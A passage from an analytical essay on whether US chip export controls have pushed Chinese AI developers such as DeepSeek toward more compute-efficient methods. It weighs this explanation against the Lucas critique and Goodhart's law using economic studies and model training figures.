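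Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, also compared listed Chinese firms with matched ones from 2015 to 2022. They found no significant change in R&D spending or R&D intensity, although the listed firms' total assets shrank. The data may be too noisy to detect a moderate rise or fall in R&D. Firms under the strictest licensing policy received more financial support from the Chinese government, and their R&D might have fallen without it. Firms under a less strict policy built up larger inventories, which is closer to the stockpiling that Lucas's argument predicts than to innovation.

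The damage to the firms is clearer. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) used financial records from 2012 to 2024 and found that listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%. It had no significant effect on solvency, so most firms shrank but survived. These firms were probably a different mix from those in Hayakawa and Yang's sample. R&D intensity usually means R&D spending divided by sales, so a firm that lost 58% of its sales but kept its R&D budget would more than double its R&D intensity.

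Albertson and colleagues also cite four other studies in which being added to the Entity List increased firms' patents, R&D intensity or other measures of innovation. The 9.9% decline is therefore one estimate in a mixed body of evidence.

### Why the results from China differ

The type of restriction probably explains much of the difference. The 2007 rule made some inputs scarce but left the importers' customers, finances and research partners mostly untouched, so the importers had both a reason to work on the problem and the money to do it. A company on the Entity List loses access to nearly all American products at once, and foreign customers and suppliers may avoid it. Huawei lost Google's services for its phones in 2019 and later its supply of advanced chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In Acemoglu's terms, a restriction on goods mainly raises the value of saving the input,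 while a restriction on a company also shrinks the output that an improvement would apply to.

The two sets of studies agree more about suppliers than about the restricted firms. After the 2007 rule, invention rose most among Chinese companies that made the controlled goods. Cao and colleagues found that patents fell at the listed firms and in fields that build on the sanctioned ones, but rose modestly in fields that the sanctioned ones build on. In both cases, Chinese suppliers no longer faced foreign competition and still had Chinese buyers with money to spend.

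A second explanation is the loss of collaborators. From 2002 to 2012, American inventors contributed to about 6% of the patents that Chinese applicants obtained at home, but about a third of those they obtained through American, European and international patent offices. Listing reduced this cooperation. A rule on goods does not directly affect such cooperation, and neither the two-input formula nor the 2007 study includes it. If exchanging ideas with foreigners makes researchers more productive, losing that exchange is like a fall in $B$, which can outweigh any extra incentive to save the scarce input.

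How quality is measured matters too, but less than the two percentages suggest. The 2007 study counts patent applications, and Chinese firms now file so many (nearly 1.6 million in 2022, up from fewer than 140,000 a year in the 1990s) that a simple count is a poor measure of useful invention. Weighting by citations should help, but Cao and colleagues could do this only for patents filed through the American, European and international offices, and a firm that has lost its foreign customers has less reason to file there. Some of the 14.0% decline may therefore reflect a change in where firms applied for patents rather than in what they invented.

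Time is a less convincing explanation. The 2007 study followed firms for six years after the rule, longer than Cao and colleagues could follow most of theirs, and the effects it found grew over that period. But if listed firms only needed more time to adapt, their losses should have started to shrink. Instead, in high-technology fields, the decline in patents became larger and statistically significant two years after listing.

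The chip controls resemble the 2007 rule more than the Entity List. They restrict one kind of product for a whole country, and developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI can still sell their services, publish their methods and read what others publish. Z.AI is an exception, because the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu. The resemblance to the 2007 rule makes it plausible that chip shortages increase invention in China, but it doesn't show how much of that invention saves compute. A shortage also makes compute-saving methods harder to discover, because experiments use compute too.

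## Whether chip scarcity has made AI development more compute-efficient

Chinese developers have built strong models with relatively little compute since the export controls began, and many commentators credit the controls. Testing that claim requires estimating what the same developers would have invented with all the chips they wanted. AI methods were already improving quickly everywhere, so an efficient Chinese model supports induced innovation only if the shortage helped make it more efficient than that trend would predict. The effect appears limited so far. The controls led DeepSeek to get more work out of each restricted chip, but there is little sign that they made algorithmic efficiency, the $A$ in the toy forecast, grow faster than it would have anyway.

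### Brookings and RAND on DeepSeek

The dispute began after DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and put the cost of training it at \$5.6 million. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, treated V3 as a result of those controls. It argued that companies with plenty of chips have little reason to use them carefully, while Chinese engineers knew they couldn't add more chips and so looked for efficient ways to train. Brookings concluded that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, and expected that China would eventually have both efficient methods and its own advanced chips.

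RAND replied a week later that American companies economise on compute too. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell small, cheap models although they have far more chips than DeepSeek. Scarcity also limits experiments, because developing a model takes a lot of trial and error and a company with fewer chips can try fewer things. Finally, the controls had hardly taken effect, because DeepSeek bought its A100 chips before the controls began and trained V3 on H800s, which the first version of the rules allowed.

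RAND also argued that if scarcity produced better innovation, startups with few chips would lead the field. This is a weak argument, since startups are also short of money, staff and data. Brookings claims that a given company invents more when chips are scarce, which can be true even if poor companies don't beat rich ones.

The point about timing is stronger, but DeepSeek's engineers have since qualified it. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000. The controls therefore already limited DeepSeek when it trained V3, even though each H800 calculated as fast as an H100.

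### The background rate

Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to estimate how quickly methods improve. They assumed that a model's capability $C$ depends on its training compute $F$ as follows:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $k$ measures how much extra compute helps, and $b$ measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of $k$, 0.168, is an average over three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because models within a generation use the same methods and differ mainly in scale. Among frontier models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six.

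That estimate is very uncertain. The first two Llama generations give factors of 5 and 4, but the third gives 20. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50.

Other methods give lower numbers. RAND cites a halving of required compute about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It found that improvements shared by all developers raised compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of that period, or about 3.5 a year. But nearly all of the gain came in the first half, so the annual average hides an uneven pace.

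This uncertainty could easily hide an induced effect. Suppose the controls raised the growth of $A$ in China from threefold to fourfold a year. After two years, Chinese methods would be 1.8 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, which adds just under 4 points in the toy forecast. Over the same two years, a baseline of sixfold rather than threefold annual growth makes a fourfold difference, or 9 points. The induced effect is therefore too small to detect by comparing China's progress with a world average. Better evidence comes from individual techniques and engineers' reasons for adopting them.

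### How DeepSeek-V3 coped with slow links

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its 671 billion parameters are in separate blocks called experts, and it uses only 37 billion parameters for any one token. In each layer with experts, a routing step picks eight of 256 for the token, and every token also uses one shared expert. The experts are on different chips, so the chips constantly send each other data. This mattered on the H800 because Nvidia had slowed its links to other chips in the same server to comply with the rules.

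Zhao and colleagues describe several ways of adapting to this hardware. The most direct was to avoid tensor parallelism during training, a common method that splits each layer's calculations across several chips, which then have to exchange results at every layer. The H800's links were too slow for this to be worthwhile.

DeepSeek's engineers also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. They had spread the 256 experts over eight servers, so a token's eight experts could otherwise all be on different servers, and the token would have to cross the network between servers eight times. Under the limit, it crosses this slower network at most four times, and the faster links inside each server then pass copies to the right chips.

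A scheduling method called DualPipe reduced the delay from the remaining data transfer between servers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this transfer took about as long as the calculations. If a step needs 10 milliseconds of each, doing one after the other takes 20 milliseconds. DualPipe overlaps them, so the step takes little more than 10. Without it, V3's two months of pre-training might have taken nearly four.

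The controls don't fully explain the last two techniques. Both deal mainly with traffic between servers, which used a separate network that Nvidia had not slowed down for China. An H100 cluster with the same network would also have gained from them, and DeepSeek found that DualPipe reduces idle time even when there is little data to send. The H800 did make the techniques more necessary, because without tensor parallelism DeepSeek relied more on spreading experts across servers.

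| Technique in V3 | Main reason DeepSeek gave | Does it reduce the operations needed for training? |
|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism in training | Slow links inside H800 servers | No |
| At most four servers per token | Network between servers slower than links inside them | No |
| DualPipe | Data transfer took as long as calculation | No |
| Mixture of experts | Cost of training | Yes |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Cost and memory | No, but each operation is faster |
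| Compressed memory of earlier text | Memory needed when answering users | Very little |

The three techniques most closely tied to the H800 let the chips spend more of their time calculating. This raises $K$ in the earlier formulas, the number of operations a developer gets from its chips, but doesn't reduce the number of operations that a given capability requires. The limit on servers may have slightly reduced capability, since it sometimes prevented a token from being sent to the experts best suited to it. DeepSeek removed that limit in V4.

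V3's training efficiency was also fairly ordinary. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. DeepSeek used 2.66 million chip-hours, which implies 35% of the H800's top speed for 16-bit numbers. A large training run on unrestricted chips might reach 40%. DeepSeek needed clever scheduling and faster 8-bit arithmetic to reach roughly the same efficiency that other companies reached without them.

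V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token, reduced its training compute the most. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. The two companies trained on similar amounts of text, so V3 took about a tenth of the compute to train. It also performed better in DeepSeek's tests.

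This comparison is the best argument for Brookings' view, because Meta had plenty of chips and chose the more wasteful design. But Google researchers had published work on large mixture-of-experts models by 2021, before the chip controls, and the French startup Mistral has used the same approach without being subject to the controls. Zhao and colleagues mention Mistral as another small company for which giant clusters are too expensive. A small budget gives a developer the same reason to save compute as a ban does, and DeepSeek would have been much poorer than Meta even without the controls.

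DeepSeek's \$5.6 million figure covers V3's official training at an assumed rent of \$2 per chip-hour. It leaves out all earlier research and test runs, so it doesn't measure how efficient DeepSeek's research was.

### DeepSeek-V4 and the cost of long texts

DeepSeek's next major series, V4, made its largest efficiency gains in processing long texts. A standard language model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work of processing a text grows with the square of its length. The model also stores results for each earlier token in the KV cache, which takes up memory on the chip.

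*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes new models that merge the stored results for several neighbouring tokens into one entry. Some layers look up only the most relevant entries, while others merge many more tokens into each entry and compare the new token with every entry. With a text of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2, even though it uses more parameters for each token.

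*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model that reduced the cache again, to 890 bytes per token, compared with about 70,000 for V3. For a text of a million tokens, V3's cache would take up about 70 gigabytes, most of the memory on an H800, while the later model's would take up less than one.

DeepSeek attributes these designs to demand for long reasoning and for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. In its V4.1-Flash report, it adds that memory and data movement had become the main obstacles to cheaper service. Every company that sells agents has these costs, but a Chinese company has an extra reason to save memory because of the American ban on high-bandwidth memory. Either motive would be expected to produce these designs, so they don't help much in telling the two apart. Zhao and colleagues were quite open about which parts of V3 were a response to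 regulation, which makes the commercial explanation for V4 somewhat more credible.

Most of these savings also don't count towards $A$, which measures training compute. Cutting the work per token to 27% reduces the compute needed for long answers, but it doesn't make training 3.7 times as efficient. It helps training indirectly, because reinforcement learning involves generating large amounts of text.

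Training the larger V4 model took about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, with 49 billion parameters used per token and 33 trillion tokens. (The rule leaves out later training stages, so the estimate's closeness to the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ isn't evidence that DeepSeek was aiming for it.) V4's total is only three times V3's, more than a year later, whereas training compute for notable models had previously grown four- to fivefold every year. A shortage of chips would produce this kind of slowdown.

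DeepSeek estimated from reasoning tests that V4 was three to six months behind the best models. That seems a small gap for a company with far fewer chips. If frontier training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency triples, effective compute grows about 13-fold, so a lag of three to six months is a two- to fourfold gap in effective compute. If the leading American models used ten times V4's compute, DeepSeek's methods must have been at least 2.5 times as efficient as theirs. If they used only three times as much, the methods were about equally efficient.

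American companies rarely publish how much compute they use for training, so estimates of DeepSeek's lead in efficiency rely on outsiders' guesses. Anthropic has disclosed that outsiders had usually overestimated its training compute. If American models used less compute than assumed, DeepSeek's methods are less exceptional than they seem.

DeepSeek found that, before fine-tuning, its V4.1-Flash model was about as capable as its larger V4 model and did 5% to 10% better on some held-out tests. V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion tokens with at most 16 billion parameters per token, which is about $4.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or less than half of the larger model's total. At Ho and colleagues' central rate of efficiency improvement, a reduction of that size takes a little over five months. The two models' reports appeared a few months apart, so DeepSeek was improving at about the background rate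 or somewhat faster. DeepSeek attributes part of the improvement to better training data.

### Chinese research after 2022

If scarcity redirects research, the change should appear in the work of many Chinese researchers as well as at one company. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looks for this change in AI papers from 2022 to 2025. The study searches titles and abstracts for six topics related to saving compute, such as cheaper training, smaller models and running AI on phones, and compares the number of contributions from researchers at Chinese and American institutions. It finds that China's position relative to the United States rose in these areas after the October 2022 controls.

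Jin and colleagues interpret this as a change in research emphasis, but they compared numbers of contributions rather than shares of each country's AI research. Suppose Chinese researchers write 1,000 AI papers in a quarter and Americans write 800, and a tenth of each country's papers are about efficiency. China leads by 20 efficiency papers. If China's total then doubles while America's stays the same, the lead grows to 120, although both countries still devote a tenth of their papers to efficiency. China's AI output grew sharply relative to America's in these years, so that growth could explain much of the result. Dividing each count by the country's total would correct for it.

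The same study measured interest in open AI software around four American policy events, three of them export controls. It counted forks, copies that developers make of public projects on GitHub. In the weeks around the events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among developers the study associated with China, and by 0.012 among those it associated with the United States.

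The study used the time of day to infer each developer's country, assigning every fork made before 6 p.m. to China and every later one to the United States. GitHub records events in universal time, so the Chinese group must also include forks from most of Europe's working day and part of the American morning. Other events also overlapped with the policies. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, within the five-week window, and a popular Chinese model would have led to more copying even without a new rule.

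Even a perfect count of forks would measure how much open software is used, not how much compute is saved. The results are associations that fit the scarcity argument and several other explanations.

### The compute needed to find better methods

RAND's claim that scarcity limits experiments depends on how much compute it takes to discover a better method. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Barnett concluded that export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods in rival countries.

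That conclusion is probably too strong, since Barnett counts only published experiments and leaves out failed ideas and most of the later work needed to show that a method works in a large model. DeepSeek's work on 8-bit arithmetic shows how much compute this later work can take. Before using the method in V3, the company tested it on two smaller models. The test on the larger one, which used about 21 billion parameters per token and roughly a trillion tokens of text, took about $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or 66 times GPT-2's total. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount also grew 2.5-fold a year, so a compute limit that was harmless in the past may slow research in 2028.

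Counting innovations treats them all as equally important, but some matter far more than others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with individual improvements removed. An earlier study had estimated that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models, even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested.

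Most of the remaining gain seems to appear only in large models. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extending these trends to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 gives an efficiency gain of about 350 times. A better balance between model size and training text multiplies this by 3.7, and other improvements multiply it by 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the better balance make up 88% of the total gain.

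The 350 figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. But if the pattern holds, a developer with little compute gains less from a new method and has more trouble noticing that it is good. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

The transformer, which is on Barnett's list, fits this view poorly. It was the most valuable method in the whole period, yet the experiments in the original paper took only $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, about 2% of GPT-2's total, on a machine with eight chips. Its full value became clear only as other companies built much larger models, and by then anyone could read the paper. Scarcity may therefore slow the recognition of good ideas more than their invention, and a country that can read about its rivals' large experiments avoids part of that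 delay.

How badly a shortage hurts research also depends on whether extra researchers can make up for missing chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If labs respond to such a change by using far more compute per researcher, the two are easy to substitute for each other.

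A simple count of operations shows that this happened, with an estimated elasticity of 2.58. But models also grew, so an experiment near the size of the best model became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu measured research compute by the number of such experiments a lab could run, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

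The two answers imply opposite directions for research, because scarce compute should push a lab towards saving labour when the elasticity is above 1 and towards saving compute when it is below 1. They also imply different losses of research effort. If a lab that relies equally on researchers and compute loses half of its compute, its total research effort falls to 73% of the earlier level at an elasticity of 2.58, and to 50% at zero. If half of the lab's effort had gone into compute-saving methods, doing as much of this work as before would take 68% of the remaining effort in the first case and all of it in the second.

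We can't tell from the data which case is closer to the truth. There are only 27 observations, at most two of them from DeepSeek. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues likewise treat a shortage of experimental compute as a possible bottleneck of unknown importance.

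### Efficiency across developers

If scarcity made companies efficient, the most restricted ones should get the best results from a given amount of compute. Mertens and colleagues provide a rough test. For each of their 809 models, they related the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to training compute, release period and developer:

$$\ln\left(\frac{y}{1-y}\right) = \text{constant} + 0.789 \log_{10} F + \text{period} + \text{developer} + \text{residual}$$

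Here $y$ is the score as a fraction, adjusted for guessing. Dividing a developer's coefficient by 0.789 and raising 10 to the result gives its efficiency relative to a group of small developers. DeepSeek's coefficient is 0.282, so it was $10^{0.282/0.789} \approx 2.3$ times as efficient, a difference that could be due to chance. The same calculation gives about 5 for Meta, 6 for Google, 7 for Alibaba and 23 for the Chinese startup 01.AI. Microsoft and Nvidia have the highest figures, around 60, and had less trouble getting chips than almost anyone.

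The data show no sign that restricted companies were more efficient as a group. However, the data stop in March 2025, before the rules on the H20, and leave out reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. A multiple-choice test also measures only part of what a model can do. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can copy anything that scarcity led it to invent. An induced improvement that spread this way would raise efficiency everywhere and leave no gap between countries.

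The study also makes V3's tenfold saving over Llama look less remarkable. After allowing for compute, developer and release period, major developers' models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Because efficiency varies this much within companies, one impressive model is weak evidence of how efficient its developer is, and even weaker evidence of how efficient developers in its country are.

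Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They expect companies without access to compute to fall behind at the frontier but to keep doing well with smaller models.

### Distillation

Some apparent efficiency comes from distillation, in which a new model is trained to imitate a teacher model whose training compute isn't counted in the new model's total. DeepSeek used outputs from R1, its own reasoning model, to improve V3. For V4, it trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. The uncounted compute in these cases was DeepSeek's own, but it is American when the teacher is an American model.

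Suppose a developer trains a model with $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP one year after the base year, when $A$ is 3. The toy forecast gives a score of 99.3. If distillation raises the score to 106, a forecaster who doesn't know about the distillation will calculate that $A$ is about 8.4, which makes the developer appear nearly three times as efficient as it is.

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress for this reason. Mertens and colleagues included them and count access to a good teacher model as part of a company's advantage. Among the major developers in their data, the smallest model to pass a basic score was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, made by shrinking a larger model and training it on the larger model's outputs. Nvidia's high efficiency score therefore partly reflects distillation, and the scores of some Chinese developers might too.

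A shortage of chips gives developers a good reason to distil, so the controls may well have increased distillation. But distillation is a known technique, and using it more is substitution rather than innovation. It also depends on access to a better model, which that model's owner can restrict.

### Delays and GLM-5.4

Events in late 2026 offer evidence for both sides of the original dispute. Z.AI claims that its GLM-5.4 model matches far larger ones. Brookings' argument predicts this kind of result, because the company is on the Entity List and so is under more pressure than most of its rivals.

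However, a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. A model with a quarter of the parameters of a larger one, trained on four times as much text, uses the same amount of training compute. Developers often train small models on more text because small models are cheaper to run. American companies also regularly release small models that match their older large ones. To show that GLM-5.4 is unusually efficient, Z.AI would have to compare training compute instead of size, and include the compute used for any models whose outputs it trained on.

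The delays at Moonshot AI and Z.AI that Reuters reported in November fit RAND's view better. If the companies could quickly make up for a chip shortage with new methods, they wouldn't expect to wait so long for their next models. Z.AI's delay also came partly from American efforts to block distillation, which suggests that some of its earlier efficiency depended on access to American models.

Moonshot and Z.AI had been under the new rule for only about a week when the reports of delays appeared, and inventors usually need longer than that to respond. American patenting took almost four years on average to respond to higher energy prices, and the Chinese firms affected by the 2007 export rule kept increasing their research for years afterwards. The delays at Moonshot and Z.AI are therefore good evidence about Chinese models in 2027, but not about those in 2030.

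## How to tell the three mechanisms apart

If a restricted developer's model scores higher than its reported compute would predict, the developer may have changed its plans before the rule took effect (the Lucas critique), left work out of the compute it reports (Goodhart's law), or found a method that needs less compute (induced innovation). The score alone isn't enough to tell these apart, but they differ in when the change starts, what else changes with it and whether it lasts. Not all economists accept these as separate explanations, and many treat Goodhart's law as another name for the Lucas critique.

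### Is Goodhart's law a special case of the Lucas critique?

In the blog post *Goodhart's Law and NGDP targeting*, the economist Scott Sumner calls Goodhart's law "sort of a humorous riff on the Lucas Critique". *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), a theoretical paper on people who report to an evaluator, treats both as one warning that people change their behaviour once they know the measure or the policy behind it.

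Goodhart largely agrees. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short retrospective, he calls his 1975 remark a throwaway line based on limited observation, and writes that it "encapsulates the core of the Lucas critique", which is that people change their behaviour when authorities change how they control them.

Some algebra supports this for the adversarial variant, in which people alter the number that others judge them by. Suppose the toy forecast is exactly right about true compute, but every developer reports only $1/u$ of what it used. True compute is then $u$ times reported compute, $F_{\text{rep}}$, and the formula becomes

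$$S = \left(100 + 15\log_{10}u\right) + 15\log_{10}\left(\frac{A \cdot F_{\text{rep}}}{10^{25}}\right)$$

If $u$ is 2.4, the constant rises from 100 to 105.7. An analyst who fits the formula to reported figures will find this higher constant, which depends on the rule because the rule causes the under-reporting. In Lucas's notation, the constant belongs to $\theta(\lambda)$, the coefficients that change with policy. But the relationship between true compute and capability has not changed.

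*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) presents a model with the same structure. A statistician fits a formula to honest data, for example to score applicants for credit, and publishes it. Later applicants alter their data as far as a better score justifies the cost. If the statistician knows that cost, they can predict these changes and correct the formula in advance. Hennessy and Goodhart present this as an application of the remedy economists drew from Lucas, which is to specify what people want, can do and know, and then recompute their choices under the new rule.

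Their result weakens an older contrast between the Lucas critique and Goodhart's law. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, found the two very similar but thought Goodhart's law more pessimistic, because only Lucas gave forecasters a way to solve the problem. Correcting for manipulation is also a way to solve it, provided that someone knows how difficult or expensive manipulation is.

Economists can derive Goodhart's law without assuming any manipulation. *Uncovering the Goodhart's Law* (Takeda and Ueda, 2005) modelled Japan as an economy in which people need cash for some purchases and the central bank switches between two interest-rate rules, only one of which responds to money growth. People know which rule is in force and choose how much cash to hold accordingly, so the ratio of national income to the money supply shifts with the rule. Nobody in the model hides or relabels anything,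 so this shift comes entirely from Lucas's mechanism. The model reproduced the variation of the ratio in Japanese data, but not its long decline.

The claim fails for other variants of Goodhart's law. According to Goodhart, central banks in the early 1970s tended to target whichever measure of money had the most stable past relation to national income, and these relations later broke down most severely for the measures they had chosen. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites work from 1985 that similarly found that the targeted measure behaved differently from the others in each country studied.

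A measure can do worse after it is chosen because people manipulate it, but luck can produce the same pattern. Suppose five measures are equally reliable and a central bank picks the one with the best record over the past ten years. Part of that record is luck, so the measure will probably do worse afterwards even if nobody reacts to the choice. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Lucas's argument doesn't apply to it because nobody has to respond to policy for it to occur. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites similar formal results, in which whether the law holds depends on how common extreme values are in the goal compared with the error in its measure.

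The causal variant can also occur without people reacting. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses wind-speed data to decide where to build windmills, which then slow the wind. Goodhart adds a case in which the authorities change their own behavior. Having set a target, they want to report success, so they may overlook manipulation they have noticed. A regulator that accepted doubtful compute figures because they made its threshold look effective would be an example.

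The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, which matters most for AI rules, is therefore a special case of the Lucas critique, but the law as a whole is not. Forecasters still have good reason to distinguish the two, because accurate measurement restores the old relation if developers have misreported compute, but even perfect measurement won't restore it if they have changed their plans.

### Why Lucas's remedy does not cover invention

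Induced innovation also fits Lucas's general formula. If a chip ban makes algorithmic efficiency grow fourfold a year instead of threefold, the growth rate of $A$ is one more coefficient that depends on policy. But Lucas's remedy, which is to hold preferences and technology fixed and recalculate everything else, can fail here. For a chip ban, a forecaster would hold fixed the value a lab places on better models, the speed of each chip and the usual path of $A$, and then work out how the lab will divide its remaining chips. The forecaster may predict all of those decisions correctly and still get the lab's capability wrong, because the ban changed the technology that the forecaster held fixed.

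A deeper version of the remedy would treat methods as something that labs decide to produce, as Acemoglu's model does. The model holds fixed how hard it is to improve each kind of efficiency and how easily labour replaces compute (the elasticity of substitution), and derives the direction of research from them. In principle, Lucas's approach could then account for invention too. But these constants are the ones economists know least about. For example, Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the elasticity for AI labs imply opposite directions for research.

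The remedy is also limited because it assumes that people choose among options they can already describe. A model of a lab's incentives might predict that the lab will put twenty more engineers on saving compute. The model is much less useful for predicting what those engineers will find, because a lab can't plan to use a scheduling method that nobody has thought of yet.

Invention and avoidance can also overlap. The off-book loans that British banks arranged under the corset used financial techniques in a new way to keep down a figure that regulators measured. Heavy enough obligations above a compute threshold could lead a developer to look for a method that brings the same model under it. If the method really uses fewer operations, the reported figure is accurate and the gain in efficiency is real. For a forecast, the accuracy of the figure matters more than the developer's reason for doing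 the research.

### What each mechanism predicts

The table applies to a single rule and a single response. Within each row, asterisks mark entries that two or more mechanisms share and so can't distinguish them.

| Observation | Lucas critique | Goodhart's law | Induced innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the change starts | Before the rule, once people expect it | When the number begins to have consequences, mostly near the cut-off | After a research lag |
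| What moves | Purchases, timing and the division of chips, together | The measured number, but not its close substitutes | Capability per unit of true compute |
| Score at a given reported compute | May rise* | Rises* | Rises* |
| After the rule ends for good | Behaviour returns to normal* | Behaviour returns to normal* | Methods remain |
| Labs outside the rule | Little affected* | Little affected* | Gain once they can read the methods |

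Timing can help identify Lucas's mechanism, the only one of the three that requires nothing more than an expectation. Chinese companies rushed to order H20s while the chip was still legal, when they had no measurement to manipulate and no shortage yet to innovate around. But an early response doesn't prove that Lucas's mechanism is at work. Training runs take months, so a developer that expects a threshold next year may shrink its run this year to stay under it. A concentration of cases near the threshold, which the bunching test looks for, is better evidence of manipulation than the date of the change.

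Induced innovation comes late because research takes time, almost four years on average for energy patents. But the effort can start early, since a lab that expects a shortage already has a reason to look for ways to save compute. Its researchers then change projects before the rule and get results after it. A late response can also have another explanation. The Reserve Bank of Australia paper points out that changing habits takes effort, so a small policy change may have no visible effect until several have added up. A slow response to four years of chip rules could therefore be a gradual change of plans rather than induced innovation.

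The three mechanisms differ in what a company changes. Under the Lucas critique, a company that expects chips to be scarce has reasons to change its purchases, leases and training schedule together. Under Goodhart's law, a company that wants to stay under a limit on one number changes that number and tries to keep everything else about the same, as Nvidia did with the A800. It has no reason to change its purchases, leases or schedule. Under induced innovation, the company's compute accounts are complete and accurate, and its model is better than older methods would have made it with the same compute.

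However, outsiders rarely see true compute. They can't tell hidden compute from a better method using published figures, because both raise the score at a given reported compute. A change of plans can also raise that score, if the lab moves work into a stage that its published figure has never covered.

Manipulation should stop soon after a rule is lifted. When Britain abolished the corset, money that banks had kept off their books returned within weeks. People should also reverse plans they changed because of the rule, but only if they believe it is gone for good. The US government's quick reversals on H20 chip exports in 2025 gave Chinese companies little reason to run down their reserves. Even if plans do reverse, chips bought early remain in use for years.

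New methods outlast a chip shortage because engineers don't forget them when chips become plentiful, but only if the methods are worth using at any price of compute. If a lab had just been running more small experiments before each large one, a well-known practice, it would probably go back to its old habits. A lasting gain in capability per unit of compute is therefore good evidence of invention. A gain that fades suggests that the lab had only switched to known methods or that the figures were wrong.

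A ban on chip sales to China doesn't restrict American labs, so it gives them no reason to stockpile unless it affects chip prices. They also gain nothing by adjusting a number to meet a limit that doesn't apply to them. But they can read DeepSeek's papers and copy any method that scarcity led it to develop. Ordinary progress spreads in the same way, so a shared gain is not in itself evidence of induced innovation. The order of adoption is more informative, because an induced method should appear first in restricted labs and elsewhere only after publication. However, a lead of a few months is easy to miss.

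### A score of 120

Take a lab that announces a new model two years after the base year of the toy forecast. It reports $10^{25}$ FLOP. Efficiency has tripled twice, so $A$ is 9, and the formula gives

$$S = 100 + 15\log_{10}(9) \approx 114.3$$

The model scores 120. The formula gives that score only if effective compute is $10^{20/15} \approx 21.5$ times its base-year level, instead of the expected 9 times. The 5.7-point gap therefore corresponds to having 2.4 times the expected effective compute.

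*How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) describes the Lucas critique as an identification problem, in which different causes can produce the same measured number. Suppose a shock to inflation carries over into the next year with strength $a$, the central bank responds with strength $f$, and each unit of that response changes the next year's inflation by $b$. An economist can estimate only the sum $a + bf$ from the data. If the estimate is 0.5, half of each shock might persist without any policy, or nine-tenths might persist without policy and the central bank might remove four-tenths. The lab's extra 2.4-fold is a similar composite, and each of the three mechanisms can account for all of it.

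On the Lucas reading, the lab expected its chip supply to tighten. Experiments mainly improve later models, which might never get the chips they need, while post-training improves the model the lab is about to release. The lab therefore moved compute from experiments to post-training. Its public figure covers only initial training, as most published totals do, so it stayed at $10^{25}$ and the lab reported it honestly. The formula failed because it was fitted to models from past labs, which had used less compute for post-training.

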